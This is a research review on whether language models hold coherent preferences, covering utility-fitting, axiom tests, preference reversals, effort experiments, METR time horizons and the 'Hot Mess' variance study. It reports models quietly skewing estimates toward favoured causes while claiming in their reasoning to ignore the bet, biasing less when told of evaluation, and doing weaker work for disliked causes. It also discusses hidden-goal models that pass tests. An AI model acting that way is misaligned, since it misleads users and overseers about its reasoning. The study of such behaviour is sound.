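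One critic reran parts of the experiment and found some noise in the results. Some fitted utilities ranked 600,000 dollars above 800,000, probably because the software had never compared the two directly. An error like this also affects the utilities of other outcomes, which those sums help determine. The critic also repeatedly gave GPT-4o-mini the same choice between saving a life and receiving money. In some batches it chose the money about 60% of the time, and in others the life about 90% of the time. When the paper's first author tried the prompt, the model chose the life more than 95% of the time.

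Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, reworded the questions and placed them inside long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated throughout. Even with a high correlation, though, many pairs of options can switch order. If two sets of utilities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.95, about one pair in ten is still in the opposite order.

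Reasoning made a bigger difference. The first author reported that when models reasoned before answering, the exchange rates moved much closer to one life for one life. The author accepted that the models do not have a single utility function in this sense, because a model's judgment of how good an outcome is depends on how much it can think first, but maintained that they still have utilities in a meaningful sense. Anyone using the fitted function therefore has to know whether the model will be reasoning.

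### Making one option better

Suppose a model prefers A to B, and a researcher then improves A slightly to make A+. If the model prefers A+ to A, it should prefer A+ to B. If it picks B, its preferences form the circle A+ > A > B > A+. This is a harder test than looking for circles among random outcomes, because A and A+ are close together and there is little doubt that A+ is better.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran this test on 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making a ladder of seven rungs, and discarded any ladder whose order GPT-5.5 did not reproduce. They then had the models compare every rung with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each at temperature zero, swapping the order of the two options in half the trials. They tested 16 setups, counting a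 model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two.

When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They did much worse when they compared rungs with other outcomes. If each of a ladder's seven rungs is compared with the same alternative, a model should never pick a better rung less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the pairings of a ladder with an alternative met this standard.

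*Incoherent Values?*, a slide version of the research from the MINT lab, describes a test in which GLM-4.5, an open model, had to choose between ten minutes of human happiness and saving an alligator. The model became less likely to choose the happiness when the happiness increased from mild to ordinary, and again when it increased from equalling the person's happiest moment to exceeding it. The wording may have contributed to the first drop. The ordinary level uses Mazeika and colleagues' original sentence, which says only that a human is happy for ten minutes, while the levels just below and above it describe the feeling at length. If the extra description affected the model's choices, they are still inconsistent, but because of the style of the sentence rather than how the model values happiness.

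Many of these drops are not circles. If the model picks A over B 90% of the time and A+ over B 75% of the time, it favours the ladder's outcome in both cases. But the drop is too large for noise around a fixed ranking, or for any fixed mixture of rankings. If A+ beats A 97% of the time, the triangle inequality requires

p(A+, B) ≥ p(A, B) − 0.03

The mixture could therefore explain a fall from 90% to 87%, but not a fall to 75%. So a model can pass Mazeika and colleagues' test for circular preferences and still give answers that no single set of utilities could produce, with or without noise.

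The 59.5% figure makes the models look worse than they are, because one drop anywhere along a line is enough to fail it. Each line has six steps. If each step independently has a 92% chance of not falling, about 61% of lines pass. A single changed answer out of 20 can also cause a failure. GLM-4.5's base version passed only 10.1% of the time, but it was scored using exact probabilities, so even a tiny drop counted against it.

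The test is lenient in one respect, because a flat line passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, at 80.1%, but only 58% of its lines showed a statistically reliable trend, so at least 22% passed without one. In many of those cases, Opus may have preferred one outcome so strongly that no improvement on the ladder could change its answer, which would be coherent. But a model that always answered A would also produce a flat line, at 50%, and pass.

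Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a formula in which each rung adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing the ladder's outcome. They tested it on held-out comparisons by pairing trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome with trials in which it did not. The formula gave the higher probability to the trial in which the model chose that outcome about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when they shuffled the rungs. So a simple utility-like formula predicts the models' choices well, even though the choices often deviate from it in detail.

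The researchers suggest that models are least consistent on topics that divide people, such as religion and personal freedom, because the training data contain the same disagreements. This may be true, but the evidence is thin, since only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom remained after the checks.

### A game with a price

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, also varied one feature of the options, but reached a more negative conclusion. They told eight models to maximise points in a game where picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. Picking 3 also brought something a model might want to avoid, such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned the model some free time. Each model answered 50 times at every level in each of six categories.

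They found what they call meaningful preference coherence in only five of the 48 combinations of model and category. They detected no trade-off in 26, and in 22 (45.8%) the model's choices changed as the level rose in a way they classed as unstable.

The paper's definition of "unstable" includes a good deal of ordinary sampling noise. A rise or fall of any size counts as stable only if the share of answers moves in the same direction at every step. GPT-4o's fitted curve for capability restrictions starts at 99% choosing 3 and ends at 6%. A model that followed this smooth curve exactly, and gave 50 answers at each level, would show at least one reversal by chance more than half the time. GPT-4o's real answers were classed as "unstable", and so as only a "weak" trade-off, even though its choices changed almost completely from one end of the scale to the other.

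The other categories don't measure coherence well either. Claude Opus 4.1 made the same choice at every level of threatened shutdown, which counts as no trade-off. But the prompt told it to maximise points, and a player who cares only about points should ignore the threat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched abruptly once the threat of deletion reached about the middle of the scale. The classification ranks this below a gradual change, but a noiseless utility maximiser would also switch abruptly. Mikaelson and colleagues have good evidence that these models differ in how they weigh threats to themselves, but much less evidence that each model's choices fit no utility function.

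### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Choices between gambles test expected utility more directly. Tak and colleagues tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often than models that did not.

To test completeness, they asked the same question with the options in both orders and allowed the answer "Indifferent". A model failed if it said it could not compare the options or if its answer changed with the order. To test transitivity, they had models compare three options in pairs. Some of the triples were easy. In one, the options were telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that causes a death, and staying silent, which also causes a death.

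In the other two tests, they told the model to maximise its monetary gain. To test continuity, they offered a choice between 20 dollars for certain and a gamble that paid 30 dollars with probability p and 10 dollars otherwise, and raised p in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the sure money to the gamble only once. To test independence, they mixed the same third prize into both options and checked whether the preference stayed the same. Any model that can calculate an average and follow the instruction will pass both tests, so high scores show that a model can maximise a goal somebody else has supplied. The Allais choices, given without that instruction, would have been a better test of independence.

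They also ran experiments without a stated goal. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose between a sure amount and a gamble whose average payoff was within 15% of that amount. With reasoning on, it switched sharply between the two options where the average payoff equalled the sure amount, as a maximiser of expected money would. When models answered without reasoning, the average payoff often had little effect on their choices. Buchanan and Foster, by contrast, found that all twelve of their models were averse to risk when choosing portfolios without reasoning. The difference could come from the reasoning or the type of question, but no single attitude to risk fits both sets of results.

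Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price they would accept for an everyday object they owned, such as a mug, and the highest price they would pay for the same object. People tend to demand more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, but every model tested would, on average, sell for less than it would pay. A trader could exploit this by buying the mug from the model and selling it back at a higher price, as with the shop that sold an item for 8 dollars and bought it back for 10.

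Psychologists in the 1970s found a related pattern in people, called preference reversal. For example, one gamble offers an 80% chance of 8 dollars, and another offers a 20% chance of 32 dollars. Both are worth 6.40 dollars on average. People often choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Risk aversion could explain the choice but not the prices, because a risk-averse person should also price the safer gamble higher.

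A 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for this pattern in 25,920 separate calls. For each of 28 pairs of gambles, the experimenter asked each model ten times which gamble it preferred, and ten times to name a selling price for each gamble. The models answered each question with no memory of the others.

To see how the scoring works, suppose a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of its answers but prices it higher only 35% of the time. If we pair a random choice with a random pair of prices, they disagree 59% of the time:

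0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59

Some of that could be noise, since two coin tosses differ half the time. But at least 45% of the answers must differ however we pair them, because 80% and 35% are 45 percentage points apart.

In the main format, models' choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The unavoidable disagreement was 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. With only ten answers per question, a model that guessed every time would show an unavoidable disagreement of roughly 16% by chance. The direction of the disagreement is harder to attribute to chance. At the lowest settings, models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the reverse in only 9.5%. Disagreement was rare when one gamble was plainly better than the other.

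Psychologists suggest that people focus on the odds when choosing between gambles and on the dollars when pricing them. Models trained on human text might have picked up this habit, or they might be reproducing the famous result from descriptions of the original experiments in their training data. In either case, one utility function plus noise does not explain the answers, because noise would not so consistently favour the safer gamble in choices and the riskier one in prices.

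### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement between these results is about scoring. A model that answers A in both orders gets quite different marks depending on who is testing it:

| Research | What has to agree | How "A in both orders" counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | choices between different pairs in one format | as indifference |
| Song and colleagues | choices between different pairs of gambles in one format | as a 50–50 choice |
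| Ajayi and colleagues | choices as one option improves | as a 50% win rate |
| Tak and colleagues (completeness test) | choices in the two orders | as a violation |

GPT-4o's answers about the car and the 3,000 dollars would therefore support a utility function in the first row and count against the completeness axiom in the last. Forced answers can also make a preferential gap look the same as a real tie. This could happen in Mazeika and colleagues' data because their models, unlike Tak and colleagues', could not say that two options were equally good.

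The results also depend heavily on whether researchers test the order of a model's preferences or their strength. Song and colleagues' majority test and Mazeika and colleagues' count of preference cycles measure only which option a model prefers. A model fails Ajayi and colleagues' test if its preference for the better option weakens, even if it still prefers that option. Many models do well on order and badly on strength, as Buchanan and Foster also found with portfolios.

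The more serious disagreement is about whether a model's ranking stays the same when the question changes. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked the same question about different outcomes, while the preference-reversal experiment asked about the same gambles in different ways. Both results could be correct, because a model could have one consistent ranking when it chooses and another when it sets prices. Instructions can also change the ranking. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to act as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. This is what one would expect if the prompt had brought out a different character with fairly consistent preferences of its own.

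We could make one utility function fit again by treating the format as part of the outcome, so that "a mug, when selling" and "a mug, when buying" have separate utilities. We could do the same for every language, instruction and reasoning setting. But the function would then need new utilities for each format, and a model's answers in one format would no longer predict its answers in another. The evidence suggests a more limited use, in which a utility function fitted to a model's choices under fixed conditions should predict most of its other choices under those conditions, except when the options have similar utilities.

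## Do the preferences measured in choice tests guide what models do?

We can predict which of two outcomes a language model will say it prefers without knowing whether it would do anything to bring that outcome about. Someone could rank 72 charities consistently and never give money to any of them. The ranking is a motive only if it changes how they act when their actions affect the outcome, for instance if they work harder when the proceeds go to a charity they ranked highly. A money pump also requires a motive, because a trader can't exploit a preference that shows up only in a questionnaire.

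### Better essays for better causes?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven chat models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, for motives. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes of four kinds. Three kinds involved saving the lives of people or animals that differed in religion, country or species, and the fourth involved enacting a policy. Using the method of Mazeika and colleagues, they fitted a utility function to each model's choices within each kind, 28 functions in all. On average, the functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and the worst predicted 88.9%.

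The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described each task as a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, might write about bike lanes first to save 60 giant pandas and then to save one cockroach. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing which outcome each was written for.

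The judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts and declared more than half of them ties. Among the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Even an offer to save 1,000 people didn't produce better texts than a competition with no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

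This could simply mean that the models can't vary the quality of their writing, or that the judges can't detect it. So Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts that offered the same prize, funding for healthcare at a children's hospital, but only some of which urged the model to try as hard as it could. Writing produced with this exhortation won 76.8% of the decided comparisons, and the exhortation had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even when the only change was calling the model "world-class" rather than "skilled", the writing won 61.2%. If preferences affect quality, the effect is small. The top of its confidence interval is 3.6 percentage points above an even split, whereas the win rate with the exhortation was 26.8 points above.

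But a model can follow an exhortation to write well, like any other instruction, without wanting anything. A better control changes only the outcome. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, such as bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, the models' texts won only 40.5% of decided comparisons with texts written for no cause. This figure excludes cases where the model refused to write. So the purpose of the competition can affect the models' work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the poor work may be a mild form of refusal.

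Something similar may have happened with ordinary policies. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the research, this advantage came entirely from policies, and the models seem to have done worse work for policies they disliked rather than better work for ones they liked.

An expected utility maximiser could behave in this lopsided way. Suppose it chooses its effort e to maximise

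p(e) · U − c(e)

where p(e) is its chance of winning, U is how much better the prize is than nothing, and c(e) is what the effort costs it. If effort is free, the maximiser should do its best for any prize with a positive U, and try to lose if U is negative. Saving one cockroach is presumably better than nothing, so such an agent would write equally good essays for the cockroach and the pandas. But it would already be doing its best for the children's hospital, and the exhortation would then have nothing to add, unless it helped the model guess what the judges liked. The models' writing therefore doesn't look like the work of an agent maximising the fitted utilities, even if effort costs it nothing.

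### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that preferences predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had five unnamed frontier models rank 72 entities that someone might donate to. Asking about pairs and asking for a complete ranking gave almost the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then tested each model in new conversations, keeping its reasoning to a minimum:

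| Behaviour | Link with the model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing 100,000 dollars between 36 entities | correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise on a donation | more refusals for less-preferred entities (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win a donation | two models slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one slightly less, two no different |
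| Completing tasks with tools to win a donation | no detectable difference |

The results for advice are weaker evidence than they seem, because asking a model "which should I donate to?" is nearly the same as asking "which do you prefer?". The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions.

The refusals are better evidence because a model could decline to give advice equally often for every entity. The reasons for refusing also varied with the ranking. Three of the models cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of their refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 1% to 2% for the most-preferred quarter. A user who saw one such refusal could not know that the model was less neutral about other entities.

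On the reading questions, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities. The tests with tools used only 69 tasks and ten entities per model, so they could have missed an effect that small. Slama and colleagues' results therefore agree fairly well with Zhou and Ackerman's, in that a model's preferences have little or no effect on how well it does a task.

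In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han compared the principles models express when asked general questions with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model told it controls a runaway trolley is still answering a hypothetical question. A gap between the two kinds of answer may show that the model's statements are inconsistent, but it can't show what the model does when something depends on its choice.

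Games are a closer test, because a model's moves determine the result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the outcomes of the final round of several games, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. Errors about the other player's payoff and environmental damage varied by game and model.

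Researchers can also infer preferences directly from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then work out which preferences would best explain its decisions. Wang and colleagues report that models were only moderately coherent on this test.

### When one number decides the outcome

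The strongest evidence that models act on their values comes from tasks in which a single answer determines the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that, because of a bet with a friend, they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In half the trials, the causes were swapped.

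The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, its estimates would fall on the favorable side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on that side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6's did about 58% of the time. The Claude models often kept revising their assumptions until the estimate crossed the threshold, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet.

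Some of this bias could come from trying to please the user, who presumably wants the good cause to get the money. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, but less strongly. The bias was among the strongest when the estimate decided only whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on rankings, Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, and in separate conversations asked them to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When it had access to a clock it could use as a source of random numbers, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits would mean after seeing them. With a coin-flipping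 tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Two Claude models showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings may partly reflect what the models thought would be good for the user, but they still predicted choices in separate conversations where the user had asked for a random pick.

### Why an estimate but not an essay?

The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study may not have believed the sponsor was real, but this seems unlikely to fully explain the result, because harmful causes affected the writing in the same sort of competition. Ackerman adds that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The giraffe bet also had a large effect, though it is no more real than the sponsor. Belief may still matter somewhat, since Betley and colleagues found that telling models they were being evaluated reduced the bias on average.

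Post-training may also teach models to put the same effort into everything. Ackerman reports that strongly urging models to do well didn't improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so they may have been doing their best already. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training models to be helpful may stop their preferences from affecting tasks framed as helping a user. The results for harmful causes show that effort isn't completely constant, but developers could have trained models to work steadily except when the cause is harmful.

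Or perhaps the ranking describes how a model answers one kind of question rather than how it behaves in general. This would fit the failed predictions in the games and the earlier finding that models rank gambles differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. It fits the leisure activity results less well, because that ranking carried over to a task with a different format and contrary instructions.

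Preferences may matter mainly when the model selects an outcome directly, as it does when it recommends a charity, refuses a request or chooses a number. That would explain most of these results. An essay can affect the outcome only by impressing the judges, so a preference for pandas doesn't favour any particular next word in an essay about bike lanes. To act on that preference, the model would have to connect the prize with the quality of its argument and so work harder. If so, a fitted utility function could be useful for predicting a model's advice but poor at predicting its effort.

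### Agents that have to do the work

Wang and colleagues gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and then made them start on the one they had chosen. In one experiment, the choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Among jobs that required the same amount of writing, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as converting Roman numerals, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, all 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Each choice determines what the model writes for the next few hundred words, but the experiments still measure only choices, so they don't show that a model would do better work on the tasks it prefers.

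Betley and colleagues measured something closer to effort. In an exploratory experiment, an agent had to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and the researchers counted its attempts. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked donations to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, the two lower correlations could be due to chance. The agents may also have given up sooner on controversial recipients out of caution. The result doesn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's, because each time an agent decides whether to retry, it is choosing between a chance that the money arrives and no chance.

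An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same model and the same two outcomes, and changing only how the model's response determines the outcome. The model would choose the outcome directly in one version, and its numerical estimate or the quality of its essay would determine it in the other two. Some of the donations could be real, with receipts that the model could check online. If the problem is that the model doesn't believe the donations will happen, its essays should improve when the money is real. If selection is what matters, the estimates should shift but the essays shouldn't, whether or not the money is real. Asking the model for its ranking in several formats would show whether any format predicts its behaviour better than the others.

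To test for constant effort, researchers could give an agent 20 rounds of revision to divide between two grant applications, one to save pandas and one to save a cockroach, so that it couldn't do its best on both. They could also let it use part of the budget it needed for its main task on extra rounds, so that helping the pandas would leave less for that task. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Betley and colleagues made their agents give up resources in this way. If agents had to do so, researchers could check whether the amount they give up matches their fitted utilities, and could try a money pump on them.

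## Do models become more coherent as they become more capable?

Grace argues that there is pressure towards coherence because inconsistent preferences waste effort, which gives whoever bears the loss a reason to get rid of them. For example, two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving won't get far towards either. She describes three ways this waste could lead to more coherence. First, an agent may notice the conflict and revise its own preferences. Second, its makers may revise them, or a selection process may favour more coherent versions. Third, more coherent agents may outcompete less coherent ones.

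In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a one-dollar discount for limiting use to the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for less than the 5-dollar membership offered. Some utility function fits these choices, as one fits any behaviour. But if the assistant internally favours a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it wants and has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to remove the conflict and leave most other things alone. For example, a creature that is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen is more likely to settle on an exchange rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin.

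Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still make Allais's pair of choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She also says coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences, although its makers' preferences may have a similar effect.

### Which pressures act on a language model?

A language model in ordinary use can't change its own weights. In its written reasoning, it may detect and correct an inconsistency, such as having priced the same bet at both 30 and 40 dollars, but the correction is lost with the context unless something saves it. An agent with permanent notes could record its prices and stick to them. A model that helps developers train its successor could have a more lasting effect if it looked for inconsistencies and tried to remove them.

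Text prediction puts no such pressure on the characters in the text, and reward training discourages only waste that lowers the score. But reward training can improve coherence without anyone aiming for it. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast real outcomes, and its forecasts of logically related events became harder to exploit. This makes sense because contradictory forecasts can't both be right. Preferences can't be checked against outcomes in this way, since no event can show that preferring Cardiff to Bangkok is wrong.

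Developers can fix the inconsistencies they notice, but they will fix them to suit their own preferences, which is not quite the same as making the model coherent. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays. It may be coherent, because a red ball on a Tuesday can count as a different outcome from a red ball on another day. But if its owner would refuse to pay $13 for a ball and finds that the AI has paid $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner will still want to change the AI.

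Companies compete on overall performance, so a wasteful system can win if it is good enough at everything else. In Andrews and Sarkar's forecasting test, models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy, so a customer comparing accuracy scores would have had only a slight reason to prefer the coherent ones.

If these pressures have much effect, more capable models should be more coherent. Some evidence supports this, since larger models make fewer circular choices and models that reason before answering satisfy the axioms more often. But one study of models' mistakes seems to be evidence against it.

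### Mistakes that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models the same question repeatedly and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. The variance share, which the researchers call "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error. It has no direct connection to the axioms.

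Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model answers A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. Write each answer as a list of ones and zeros, so that A is (1, 0, 0). The model's average answer is then (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Using squared error, one of the versions the researchers tried:

- bias² = 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24
- error = 0.4 × 2 = 0.80, because the model is wrong 40% of the time and each wrong answer is a squared distance of 2 from the right one
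- variance = 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56

The variance share is 0.56/0.80, or 70%. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% is right just as often, but its share is 60%, because its wrong answers are all B. A model that always answers B has a share of zero.

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. These models are well behind those of late 2026. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For the software repairs, they recorded which of the project's tests the model's code passed.

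When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned on average, the variance share rose with reasoning length across the models and tasks. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time. Since models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had a higher variance share than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

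Giving models a larger reasoning budget instead slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers cut the variance in proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo an action and try again.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger versions of Qwen3. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which means that they improved faster at heading for the right point than at moving there steadily.

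The paper also reports a survey in which one group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. This is weak evidence about waste, because people may call a thermostat coherent because it does only one thing. A large company pursues many aims and could look less coherent than a thermostat even if it trades them off efficiently.

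### Is variance the same as incoherence?

Critics pointed out that a model can have a high variance share and rarely make a mistake. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer B to a question with probability e and otherwise answers correctly. Its error is 2e and its variance is 2e(1 − e), so its variance share is 1 − e. The share is 99% for a model that is wrong 1% of the time and 10% for one that is wrong 90% of the time. On a question like this, the share rises simply because the model has improved. Accuracy and variance share are less closely linked across many questions, because a model may get most of them right every time and a few of them wrong every time.

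Question difficulty is another problem. When questions are easy, most of the remaining errors could come from a few questions that the model always gets wrong, perhaps because the answer key is mistaken. Comparing attempts at the same question avoids this, but the question itself could still make errors more scattered in long attempts than in short ones, whichever model answers it. For example, a question might have one wrong answer that a short argument can support, and others that need a long argument. Mistaken short attempts would then agree with one another, and mistaken long ones would vary more, like the models with shares of 60% and 70%.

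The bigger difficulty for coherence arguments is that variation between runs doesn't violate the axioms. A model that fits a single utility function plus noise can vary a lot, and a model can also make the same circular choices every time, with no variance. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts hardly changed between runs, but they were still incoherent in a way a trader could exploit.

The variance share also doesn't measure consistency within a run. Suppose an agent picks a goal at random at the start of each run and pursues it to the end. Its results would differ greatly between runs, but within each run it would act like an agent with a single utility function, so its choices would never add up to a guaranteed loss of money.

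Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted that parts of the team's public summary were sloppy, and the team revised it to stress that the measure describes only what errors consist of. He argued that it is still worth knowing what the remaining failures will look like, because AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but not to change the mix of bias and variance. If a model is going to pursue something nobody trained it to pursue, he would rather it did so in only some runs. He also expects measured trends to predict the failures of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. He argued that a deceptive model with a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

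That last claim holds only if the model misbehaves during the test. A model that answers correctly until it detects an opportunity to do something else produces no errors during the test to divide into bias and variance. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They also say a model could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it.

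### Finishing longer tasks

Models have also become able to finish much longer tasks, which would be hard to do without some kind of consistency. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by giving models tasks and recording or estimating how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

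p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human would need, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its periodically updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

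The exact figures are uncertain. In January, METR had 31 tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of them. The upper end of its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was about 12 hours, 2.3 times its estimate. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI systems as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

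The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than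 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Success rates on real work are lower, but they are rising too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He may well be right about the level of performance, but the success rates at OpenAI still rose substantially.

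None of this contradicts Hägele and colleagues, because a model can fail less often while its remaining failures become less consistent. The time horizon doesn't distinguish consistent failures from inconsistent ones. Suppose a model passes each task of a certain length on half its attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, its bias² and variance are both 0.25, so its variance share is 50%. Another model with the same success rate always passes half of these tasks and never passes the others, so its variance share is zero.

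To finish a long task, an agent has to keep working towards the same result, remember what it has ruled out and recover from mistakes. If one uncorrected mistake ruined a 200-step task, an agent that never corrected its mistakes would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time to succeed half the time. An agent that succeeds must therefore be very reliable or good at correcting its mistakes.

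But the user chooses the goal. An agent that spends many hours making a program faster may spend just as long making it easier to read if someone asks for that instead. It doesn't need a settled trade-off between speed and readability, because a pass-or-fail task requires only one outcome, while the expected utility axioms are about how an agent ranks several outcomes.

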